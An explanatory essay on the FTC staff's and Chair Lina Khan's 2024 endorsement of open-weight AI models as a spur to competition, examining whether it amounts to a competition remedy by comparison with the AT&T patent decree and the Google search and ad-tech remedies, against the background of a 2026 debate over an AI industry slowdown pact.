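# The FTC's 2024 endorsement of open-weight foundation models as a competition remedy

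## Open-weight models, the FTC and the antitrust rules involved

On July 10, 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, argued in a blog post that AI models anyone can download would help keep AI markets competitive. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, made the same argument to start-up founders on July 25 in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024). Their position matters again because leading AI firms now talk of slowing the technology down together, and a joint limit that extended to publishing models would cut off what FTC officials had praised as a source of competition.

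Serious talk of a joint slowdown began in September 2026 with an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI firms in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that within days four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. These included Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged harm is to paying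 subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

A limit on pace need not limit the publishing of models, and the industry does not agree that it wants to limit publishing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the US government to leave downloadable models unrestricted. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they warned that premature restrictions would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. Anthropic did not sign, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied in a company statement that month that he had ever sought a ban. An industry pact to withhold models is therefore hypothetical for now, though less remote than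 it was in 2024.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can build into many different products. The same model may draft letters in one product and summarise medical notes in another. Its output for a given input depends on its weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, describes weights as the numerical values a model learns from a very large number of examples during training. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

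The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the files containing its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps those files private, and customers use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

A hospital that uses a closed model to summarise patient records sends those records to the developer or to a cloud firm the developer has chosen. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, it can run the model on its own machines and keep the records there. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, single out health care and finance as fields where this matters, because firms there are often not allowed to share data freely.

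The hospital can also change the model. It can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the hospital's own examples, such as past summaries that its doctors approved. It can store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, or remove some weights (pruning). NTIA notes that such changes usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, and OpenAI offered it for GPT-3.5 by January 2024. But the customer gets only the methods the developer supports, which Kapoor and colleagues judge generally costlier and more restrictive.

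Open weights also make it easier to change providers. A holder of the weights can run them on its own computers, on machines rented from a general cloud provider such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, or through a specialist model-hosting service. If one host raises its price, the holder can take the same files, including any changes it has made, to another. A customer of a closed model who dislikes the new price has to switch to a different model, then test and adjust everything it has built on the old one. Khan pressed this point with founders, telling them that open weights could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers".

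Finally, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. Closed developers regularly retire old versions, which breaks products and makes research hard to repeat. Nobody can recall published weights. The French firm Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Even when a developer persuades a download site to remove a model, people can keep using and sharing the copies they already have.

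That permanence has a drawback, because a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use them or cut off a user who commits fraud, and users can fine-tune the safeguards away. Much of the safety debate is about marginal risk, meaning how much danger publication adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

### Why "open-weight" says less than "open source"

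People often call these models "open source", a term from software. Open-source programmers publish their source code, the instructions that people write and read, under a licence that lets anyone study, change and redistribute it. Anyone with the code can rebuild the program. Khan's example was Linux, an operating system more than thirty years old that now runs the New York Stock Exchange.

A model's weights are the product of training, but rebuilding the model would also require the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Kapoor and colleagues count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even when the developer keeps the data and code secret and attaches conditions to use. A hospital can adapt such a model, but it cannot tell from the weights alone what data the model was trained on, and it would struggle to check the developer's account of how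 the model was made.

The licence conditions matter more for competition than the missing data does. A licence may forbid the user to compete with the developer. A model under such a licence is still open-weight, but it is closed to the use that an antitrust agency would care about most. Khan raised this problem. She also explained that the FTC uses the term "open-weights models", meaning only that the weights are publicly available, because the software definition of open source "does not translate neatly to AI".

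NTIA lists several arrangements between fully open and fully closed models: access for vetted researchers only, staged release (in which a developer publishes more of the model as it learns about the risks), and open base models on which a firm builds a closed consumer product. A firm that wants to limit releases, whether alone or together with other firms, therefore has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

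### The layers of the industry

Whether open weights help competition depends on the market. At its Tech Summit on AI, the FTC divided the industry into three layers: hardware and infrastructure, data and models, and the applications that people use. A finer division is more useful for open weights, because a newcomer who downloads a model gains a lot in some markets and almost nothing in others.

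| Layer | What firms supply | What a newcomer gains from published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models, with Nvidia the best-known maker | Nothing directly; it still has to buy or rent them |
| Cloud | Rented computing power, such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure | A choice of provider, since the model is not tied to one |
| Model development | Training of new foundation models | A finished model to start from, if the licence allows |
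| Hosting | Running models for others for a fee, as Together and Amazon Bedrock do | A model to offer without having trained one |
| Applications | Products for businesses and consumers | A base to build on without asking the developer for access |

Some companies work in several of these layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications, so a gain for its rivals in one layer may not affect its position in the others.

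Khan made the broad claim when she spoke of open weights' potential to promote competition "across the AI stack", meaning in every layer. The case is easier to make near the bottom of the table, where the cost of training a model would otherwise keep small firms out. It is hardest to make at the top, because a free model does nothing to close a gap in chips. NTIA compared Meta's plan to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024 with the few hundred at leading universities, and called the effect of open weights on such disparities uncertain. A claim that open weights "reduce concentration" can therefore be tested only if it specifies a layer.

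### How the FTC speaks

Up to five commissioners lead the FTC and decide by majority vote. The agency puts its name on many kinds of text, most of which the commissioners never vote on, so a firm that wants to know what the law requires of it has to check which kind it is reading.

The July 10 text was a staff post, which the FTC's index lists under "Technology Blog". The think tank TechFreedom (2024), in remarks to the Commission, cited its author as "Staff in the Office of Technology". The FTC describes that office's staff as in-house technical experts who work with the lawyers in its competition and consumer protection bureaus. The post records what informed people inside the agency thought, but it did not bind the commissioners, companies or courts. The agency has since taken it off its website, as Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports.

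A chair's speech carries more weight, since the chair directs the staff and largely sets the agenda, but it is still the view of one commissioner. In September 2026, Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, was asked about AI firms that seek antitrust exemptions. He answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" and said he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lawyers will read such a remark closely for what the agency might do next, but they cannot cite it as a rule.

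A policy statement that the commissioners adopt by vote is the FTC's official account of how it intends to use its powers, though a court may read the law differently. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department issued a policy statement on cybersecurity, which explained that firms could normally share technical information about threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a possible model for AI safety. In July 2026, the FTC asked for public comment on a draft policy statement on AI. According to Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'*, the draft deals mainly with companies that mislead users about political slant in their chatbots.

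By contrast, the Commission issues an order against a named firm, after a trial or as part of a settlement. The order can require the firm to stop a practice, sell a business or license a technology, with financial penalties for disobedience. In the strict legal sense, a "competition remedy" is a measure of this sort, ordered or agreed to cure a violation. The phrase is also used more loosely for any policy meant to restore competition, and only this looser sense fits a blog post without further argument.

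Khan's remarks on open weights were advocacy, unlike the official acts with legal consequences that she mentioned in the same speech. Those acts were a lawsuit to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, a formal inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and a rule banning noncompete clauses in employment contracts, which a federal court set aside the month after the speech.

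### What the law forbids

Three provisions matter for firms that might limit model releases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 of the act forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of offering something better, and from attempting or conspiring to do so. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers.

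Section 1 applies only to agreements between two or more parties, so it does not cover a company that decides on its own to keep its weights private or delay training its next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced such a delay on November 30, 2026, putting off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic and a rival had agreed to wait, the delay would have raised a Section 1 question. Section 2 can apply to a single firm, but only if it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to gaining it, and merely refusing to give away a valuable product rarely violates Section 2.

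The provisions also differ in who can use them. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, and harmed private parties can sue under it, as the four consumers did in September 2026. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, which covers conduct that violates the Sherman Act and, on the Commission's reading, some conduct that does not. In his remarks for TechFreedom (*Remarks of Andy Jung*), Jung urged the FTC to use the consumer protection half of Section 5 against people who run scams with open-weight models, and argued that this would work better than new laws aimed at the models themselves.

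Agreements between firms can harm competition through collusion or exclusion. Suppose a town has three bakeries. If two of them agree to close on Sundays, or to charge the same high price for a loaf, they are colluding. They have stopped competing with each other, and this harms their customers. The third bakery benefits because it can open on Sunday and take their trade. If the two instead persuade the only local mill to stop selling flour to the third, they are excluding it. This harms the third bakery first and customers later, when they have fewer places to buy bread.

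Both complaints have already come up over the proposed AI slowdown. The subscribers' lawsuit alleges collusion, claiming that the four firms agreed to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight see the same legal risk in any pacing agreement, which a court could treat as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Ferguson suspected exclusion. He worried about the companies outside the arrangement and accused the firms of asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

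An agreement among developers to withhold weights could be challenged as both collusion and exclusion. The firms that signed it would no longer compete with each other by offering open models, and the start-ups and hosting companies that would have built on those models would lose an important input. How a court classifies the agreement matters because judges condemn some agreements outright, under the per se rule, and weigh the effects and justifications of others, under the rule of reason.

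## What FTC staff and Chair Khan said about open-weight models

FTC staff's interest in open models grew out of a concern about who controls the resources needed to build AI. On June 29, 2023, a year before Khan's speech, the agency's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology published a blog post titled *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video. FTC staff argued that if a few companies controlled something every generative AI developer needs, they could use that control to distort competition in the products made with it.

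In the post, staff named three such inputs: data, skilled people and computing power. An established company may have spent years collecting data from its own users, and it is more likely than a newcomer to have good tools for gathering data elsewhere. Engineers who can build foundation models are scarce, which gives a powerful employer a reason to lock them in with noncompete clauses. Computing power is expensive and comes from a few cloud firms. Staff cited reports that a chip shortage had led Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to limit how much computing power customers could get. They acknowledged that holding a lot of data is not in itself illegal, but they were concerned about what a firm with such advantages might do to keep them.

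### How open models entered the argument

A newcomer can avoid much of the cost of training by fine-tuning an existing model. Staff mentioned low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique for adapting a model to a particular task on consumer-grade graphics chips. But the developer still needs a model to start from. It can make a deal with a company that owns one, pay to train its own, or download an open one. Without open models, a firm too small to train its own depends on a larger company that may also be its competitor.

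FTC staff cited image generators as an example of open models working as they hoped. After closed image generators made major advances in 2022, open ones with similar abilities appeared and, according to staff, soon overtook the closed models that had inspired them. Nearly anyone could then develop an image generator with less data and cheaper hardware. Staff concluded that open models might open up the field more generally if they could match proprietary models in quality. That condition matters because a free model is of little use to a start-up if customers prefer a rival's product built on a better model.

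The post also gave two warnings that Khan later repeated. Malicious users had removed the built-in restrictions from open image generators and used the generators to make intimate images of people without their consent. Some firms had also used what staff called "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company gives its software away until it has enough customers and data, then closes it to lock in those customers and exclude competitors.

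Most of the post covered other ways a large firm might hold rivals back. Such a firm might sell its AI only with a product customers already need, favour its own partners when renting out computing power, or buy up promising competitors. Staff wrote almost entirely about what firms "could" or "may" do. Their only enforcement example from the chip and AI industries was Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022 after the FTC challenged it.

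### The software analogy in the July 2024 post

By the summer of 2024, FTC staff had replaced "open-source" with the narrower term "open-weights", and on July 10 they published a post on the subject, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. The post is no longer on the FTC's website, so the evidence for its wording comes from people who quoted it that year.

*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a section of NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models, quotes FTC staff as writing that the history of open-source software "provides a vision of the value that could result" from open-weight models. Staff listed more innovation, stronger competition, better consumer choice and lower costs. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, quoted what it described as the conclusion of the staff's post. Staff wrote there that open-weight models "have the potential" to drive innovation, cut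 costs, widen choice and benefit the public, as open-source software had done. The quoted conclusion does not mention competition.

Staff were arguing by analogy, and they worded the claim as a forecast. Jung (2024) dropped that caution when he quoted the same sentence in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*. He began the quotation after the words "that could result" and supplied his own verb, saying that staff "correctly" noted that open-weight models enable innovation, drive competition and reduce costs. Anyone who knows the post only from Jung's remarks would mistake the staff's forecast for a finding.

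The history of software is also less encouraging than the analogy suggests. Open-source software lowered costs for a great many people, but it did not stop a few firms from dominating the technology sector, and those firms used it for many purposes as they grew. A company that publishes its tools can set the standard that others build to and profit from the unpaid work of outside programmers. NTIA quoted the FTC staff's sentence right after a passage on how open source can help large companies.

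In the passages Jung quotes, staff also said that open-weight models offer better privacy, security and auditability (how easily people can inspect a system) when they run on a consumer's own device instead of a company's server. They recognised that the "lowered costs and barriers" that help start-ups will also help criminals, and named "spam, scams, and other harmful uses".

In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the FTC had recognised benefits for portability, meaning how easily a customer can move to another provider, and had warned companies against "open-washing", or misrepresenting how open their AI is. He probably drew on the July post as well, since neither "portability" nor "open-washing" occurs in the 2023 post or in Khan's speech.

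### What four competition authorities agreed on

On July 23, 2024, Khan signed a joint statement with Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's competition commissioner; Sarah Cardell, head of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority; and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department. The first risk listed in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) is that a small number of companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that foundation models require, and so gain outsized influence over how AI develops. FTC staff had described the same risk a year earlier.

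The four officials also feared that large digital firms would extend their existing power into AI, for instance by controlling the channels through which AI products reach customers, and would use investments and partnerships to neutralise potential rivals. Their proposed principles for protecting competition were that powerful firms should deal fairly with others, AI products should be able to work together, and customers should have a real choice among products and business models.

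The signatories did not mention open weights or open source. Khan therefore had the support of the other three officials when she argued that control of inputs threatens competition, but not when she argued two days later that open weights would help. The signatories did not apply their principle of choice to open models, though a reader could stretch it to cover them, since offering a model as a free download is a different business model from selling a paid service.

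The officials also did not commit to any particular action. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that they did not mention specific enforcement, but it took the statement as a sign of closer scrutiny to come. The officials stressed that each authority would continue to make its own decisions under its own laws.

In a sentence that bears on the safety debate, Vestager and colleagues promised to examine closely any claim that making AI products work together requires sacrifices in privacy or security. A firm can make its model work with other companies' software through an API, without publishing the weights. But the promise suggests that the four would have been wary of a powerful company that gave security as its reason for keeping rivals out.

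### The argument Khan put to founders

Khan gave her speech at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and advises start-ups, so she was addressing people whose costs would fall if good models were free. Her argument had four premises:

1. Foundation models are costly to build, because the developer needs skilled engineers, computing power and data.
2. Large companies that control these inputs can shut out smaller ones that lack them.
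3. Open weights lower the cost of entry, because a start-up can spend its money on a product instead of on training a model.
4. Open weights protect start-ups from closed developers that suddenly raise their prices, and from cloud firms that act as gatekeepers.

She concluded that open-weight models have "tremendous potential" to promote competition at every layer of the industry, and through competition to encourage innovation.

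Khan had just made the point about control of inputs with Vestager and the others, but she put it more bluntly to the founders: "If you control the raw materials, you can control the market." She thought such control would likely lead to fewer exciting products from even fewer companies.

Part of the claim about entry costs was that venture capital funds could pay for new uses of existing models instead of another training run. This makes sense for companies that build products on top of models, but it does much less for a company that wants to train a leading model of its own. NTIA likewise expected open weights to have little effect on the developers of the most advanced models and to increase competition among applications. Khan's premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one she drew.

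On prices, Khan said only that developers who use open models are "less likely to have the ground shift under them". She could have added that a closed developer has a reason to keep its prices down, even for customers who never leave, if it knows they could move to an open model. The strength of that incentive depends on how good the open model is and how much work it takes to switch. The promised freedom from cloud gatekeepers is also limited, because a start-up that downloads a large model still has to rent machines to run it, though it can choose whose.

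Khan left out the condition from 2023 that open models must match proprietary ones in quality. The omission may have seemed small at the time. Two days before she spoke, on the same day as the joint statement, Meta had released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the model seemed to fall a bit short of the leading ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but was by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay published with the model that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Khan's case for openness was thus close to the one Meta was making for its own product.

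Khan called openness "just one way" to give start-ups a fair chance and said the FTC was also dealing with the inputs for training directly. These efforts, she said, included the noncompete ban, the Nvidia lawsuit, and warnings to large companies not to collect more user data by quietly changing their terms of service after the fact. Open weights let a start-up get by without those inputs, whereas these measures were meant to reduce large firms' control over them.

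Khan did not ask anyone to publish weights or propose that the government require it. The word "remedy" does not appear in her prepared text, the 2023 staff post, the joint statement, or the passages that NTIA, Jung and the AI Alliance quoted from the July 10 post.

### The owner may close the model later

Khan told the founders that it matters who develops and owns an open model, and she repeated the staff's warning about "open-first, closed-later" strategies. In her version, a firm uses openness to attract developers and grow quickly. Growth brings network effects, making the product more valuable as more people use it, and gives the firm data to improve it. Once developers depend on the product, the firm closes it.

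Khan's main example was Meta. In one of its lawsuits against the company, the FTC pointed out that Meta had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook and later restricted access for those that challenged it. She added that the Justice Department's lawsuits against Google alleged "a version of this story too".

The comparison with Facebook is imperfect because Meta runs Facebook as a service and could cut a developer off overnight, whereas it cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded a model. Meta can, however, keep its next model closed. A start-up that had built its product on the old model could keep using it, but would fall behind as competitors paid for something better. This danger is slower than the one Khan described, but still serious because models become outdated quickly.

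The data part of Khan's warning fits open weights less well. When other people run a model on their own machines, its developer usually does not see what they ask it or how they rate the answers. NTIA cites Kapoor and colleagues, who count this missing feedback as a disadvantage for open developers. But a company can gain from openness without watching its users. NTIA mentions that outside programmers may improve the technology behind a company's internal systems, and that wide adoption may let the company sell licences later. Khan's warning still holds, but a model developer would probably build its advantage more through adoption and outside labour than through user data.

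Khan advised policymakers across government to be "vigilant of this playbook" and said that antitrust enforcers already were. She had said that a company that published its weights and later stopped might attract enforcers' attention, but she announced no such vigilance towards companies that had kept their models closed from the start. If firms took her warning seriously, it could give a cautious company a reason not to publish at all, though she plainly intended the opposite.

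### The licence may forbid competition

Khan called licence terms "crucial", because a developer could publish weights on conditions that prevent others from using them to "meaningfully compete". Such conditions would undermine her argument that open weights let new firms into a market.

Khan did not name a licence or say which terms she would consider acceptable, and the effects of licence terms vary widely. NTIA cites a 2023 news report that Meta would charge the largest cloud companies to use its Llama 2 model. Such a fee affects Meta's biggest rivals but not most start-ups. A ban on using a model to develop competing models would most restrict small AI developers and would barely affect a company that only wants to summarise invoices. To judge whether a release helps competition, an enforcer would have to read the licence and consider its effect on a particular market.

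Licence terms can also make it easier for a company to close its models later. A company that releases one model under generous terms may attach stricter terms to the next without withdrawing anything. Developers could still download the new model, but it would be less useful for competing with the company.

### Criminals may use the model

Khan's last qualification was that bad actors use open models for "troubling and even illegal activities". Her examples were cloning people's voices to defraud consumers and creating sexually explicit images of people, including children, without their consent. "This isn't speculation," she said, and she asked her listeners to be clear-eyed about the risks even as they embraced openness.

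Khan's examples resembled those of her staff, who had written about intimate images in 2023 and about spam and scams in July 2024. The fraud examples also fell within the FTC's authority over deception, which lets it pursue a fraudster who uses a cloned voice whether the model is open or closed.

At the same event, Scott Wiener, a California state senator, defended SB 1047, his bill to make developers of very large models test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harms such as mass casualties. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher, attacked the bill, which would restrict open-weight models. Understanding AI reported Khan's remarks in an article on the bill, as part of the case for open-weight models. Her prepared text argues for open weights, but it does not mention SB 1047 or discuss biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or any other catastrophe of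 the kind the bill addressed.

### How the press and advocates received it

Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) presented the speech as intervening in a dispute within the AI industry. The article described open-weight models as disclosing what a model "picked up" in training. This is misleading because someone who downloads the weights can run and change the model but cannot read its training data from them.

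In *FTC Chair*, written for Sherwood News, Keegan emphasised that Khan spoke of "open weights" and avoided "open source". He wrote that she did so because models merely labelled "open source" do not make their weights available, but that was not her reason. Many developers who call their models open source do publish the weights, and the question is whether publishing weights alone justifies the term.

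Keegan and Understanding AI both quoted Khan on the benefits for small companies, but neither mentioned her caveats. Their readers would not have learned from them that she had cited Meta, the developer of the week's most prominent open-weight model, as her example of a company that attracted developers with openness and later shut some of them out.

Advocates of open models welcomed the position. Speaking to the Commission on August 1, Jung said it was "wise to publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize" open-weight models, and he contrasted this approach with SB 1047. NTIA had just recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, and the AI Alliance was pleased that this was in line with what it called the FTC's recent statement. Both treated a post by staff in one office as the view of the agency, as did Venzke, who wrote of what "the Federal Trade Commission" had recognised.

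The FTC's five commissioners, including Khan, did not always agree about AI. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, issued a statement dissenting in part over a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and other companies. Not everyone at the agency spoke as hopefully about open models as Khan did. MLex's *Antitrust enforcers ought to examine open-source AI ecosystem ‘more carefully’* reports an FTC official's view that open-source AI has both benefits and disadvantages, which affect how new companies enter the market.

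## Whether the endorsement was a remedy, and whether it still stands

Whether FTC staff and Khan's praise for open-weight models in July 2024 was a "competition remedy" depends on what the phrase means. If one company owns the best foundation model and keeps its weights private, a regulator who wants the model opened has four options, and each leaves the company in a different position.

| What the regulator does | Example | What the company has to do |
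|---|---|---|
| States a policy preference | A speech in favour of open-weight models | Nothing |
| Signals how it may enforce the law | A warning that it will look hard at companies that close an open model | Nothing yet, though its lawyers will take note |
| Settles a case on conditions | A deal that lets the company buy a rival if it keeps publishing the rival's models | Whatever it agreed to, or pay penalties |
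| Wins a court order | A judgment, after a trial, that the company must open its model to competitors | Obey, unless a higher court steps in |

The July 2024 texts stated a policy preference. Khan's warning at Y Combinator about "open-first, closed-later" strategies also signaled possible enforcement, but it gave the owner of a closed model no reason to open it.

Neither text contained a settlement condition or a court order, and the FTC does not seem to have ordered any company to publish a model's weights. Khan mentioned no such order when she described the agency's work on AI in 2024, and one would have been widely reported. By contrast, in a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition software that it had developed with its users' photos.

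### What Khan meant by a remedy

On February 27, 2024, five months before she spoke at Y Combinator, Khan explained her idea of a remedy at RemedyFest, a Washington event on competition in digital markets. In the prepared text, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she said the FTC wanted remedies that were easy to administer, with clear rules on how companies develop and use the inputs for AI. To protect consumers, some sensitive data, such as health records and people's locations, would be off limits for training. To protect competition, a remedy should "restore the competition lost through the illegal conduct" and not let a company keep the scale and data it had gained by breaking the law.

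By Khan's own standard, a remedy starts from illegal conduct. She accused no AI developer of breaking the law by keeping its weights private, so open weights were not a remedy in that sense. She also did not mention them at RemedyFest.

Khan did, however, praise a case in which the government forced a company to open its technology. In 1956, the telephone company AT&T agreed to license its existing patents for free. She said research had shown "waves of follow-on innovation" from young and small companies. That result is in the research, but she left out another finding that matters a good deal for AI.

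### AT&T's patents

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, dominated American telephone service in the 1950s. They owned or controlled 98% of long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones. The local operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's own manufacturer, which as a result made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment.

The US government sued AT&T in January 1949, claiming that it had shut competitors out of the equipment market through exclusive contracts and by refusing to license patents. The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would become three competing companies. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered the Bell System vital to national defence. In 1956 the parties settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court issues as its own order. AT&T kept Western Electric,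 but it had to license its existing patents to anyone without charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. To see whether other companies built on them, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often later patents cited them. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so an increase in citations from companies outside the Bell System suggests that more people were building on Bell's inventions. Because citations would have changed somewhat over time even without the decree, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) used closely matched patents from other owners as a control group in the published version of the study.

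The case suits this kind of study partly because AT&T was not broken up. Governments often combine compulsory licensing with a break-up, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Also, about 58% of the patents were used mainly in industries where Bell did not compete, so the economists could compare those industries with telecommunications, where Bell allegedly blocked its rivals.

In the first five years, the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose follow-on innovation rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. By a rough calculation, the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Bell built less on its own inventions afterwards, but the loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere.

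None of the increase in follow-on innovation came in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued to open. A new company could now use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but it had no customers, because Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Watzinger and colleagues concluded that compulsory licensing alone does not end a monopolist's hold on a market if the monopolist also controls access to buyers.

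This is partly encouraging for open weights, because most companies that would use a free model want to build products in fields such as medicine or accounting, where the model's developer may not compete. They resemble the small companies that took Bell's transistor patents into new industries. But a start-up that wants to challenge the developer's own chatbot is more like the telephone manufacturer. It may get a good model for free and still fail because the developer has deals with smartphone makers, or because the start-up's cloud provider favours a partner.

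The 17% figure does not carry over to AI, though. Patent citations measure innovation only roughly, and Bell had less to lose than an AI company would. Regulators set its prices to give it a return on its investment, and it could not enter the industries that its patents helped. A developer that makes its money by selling access to a model might spend much less on the next one if a court made it give the current one away.

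### Google's data and code

The closest recent parallel is an order that Google share data from its search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones from Apple, Samsung and others. Google paid more than $20 billion a year for these deals, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Mehta refused and instead ordered the data sharing to help Google's competitors.

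Under the remedies described in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026), Google must give competitors part of its index (a database of websites and their content) and data on what people search for and how they respond to the results. Google must also license its search results to competitors, who can show them to their users while building their own search engines. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries, and that share is meant to shrink over the five-year licence. Only "qualified competitors" can take part, but these may include AI companies.

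Sharma points out that Google can still pay to be the default and competitors will receive only a small part of what a search engine needs. But he thinks the data sharing could work if the prices are low and the data is recent. His worry about default deals suggests that Google's competitors are in a position similar to that of AT&T's would-be competitors in the 1950s.

The order has had little effect so far. It came into force on February 3, 2026, but by May the expert committee overseeing it had not set licence terms, privacy safeguards or the criteria for a qualified competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google asked the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. It also argued that companies such as OpenAI should get no data in any case, because generative AI products "did not even exist" in the period the lawsuit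 covered and their makers had no need "to free-ride on Google's success".

The government has appealed for stronger remedies. In July it asked the court to consider banning all payments by Google to be the default search engine (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). In November the technical committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results without being able to use them for "grounding", or supporting a chatbot's answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

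In another case against Google, the government asked for something closer to open weights. After Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology, the Justice Department wanted the company to sell its advertising exchange and open-source its "final auction logic". The National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* describes this logic as the rules or code that pick the winning advertisement when a web page loads.

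Brinkema rejected both requests in September 2026. Google must instead publish technical documentation on how its system chooses advertisements. For each advertisement shown, it must also provide a file with the competing prices, any adjustments to them and why the winner was chosen, according to The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. A monitor may read the source code, but competitors may not. Brinkema's changes will last six years, not the fifteen the government sought, and Google plans to appeal her finding that it broke the law, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

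Brinkema gave competitors the information she thought they needed and let Google keep its code. A judge deciding whether to make a developer release an AI model's weights would probably look for a similar compromise. For example, if competitors' real complaint was that the developer charged them more than its own partners, the judge could order equal access through the API without requiring the developer to release the weights.

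### What an order to publish weights would need

A judge can order a company to publish its weights to help competition only if the company has broken the law. Keeping a model private is normally legal, so the violation would have to be something else, such as exclusive contracts that deprived other developers of computing power or an illegal agreement with competitors.

The FTC could get a commitment sooner through a settlement, most plausibly over a merger. Watzinger and colleagues note that authorities often approve mergers on the condition that the companies license their technology. If a closed developer wanted to buy an open one, the FTC could consent only if the buyer promised to keep publishing the models. The FTC would still need a credible claim that the merger would otherwise be illegal, since a company that expected to win in court would have little reason to agree.

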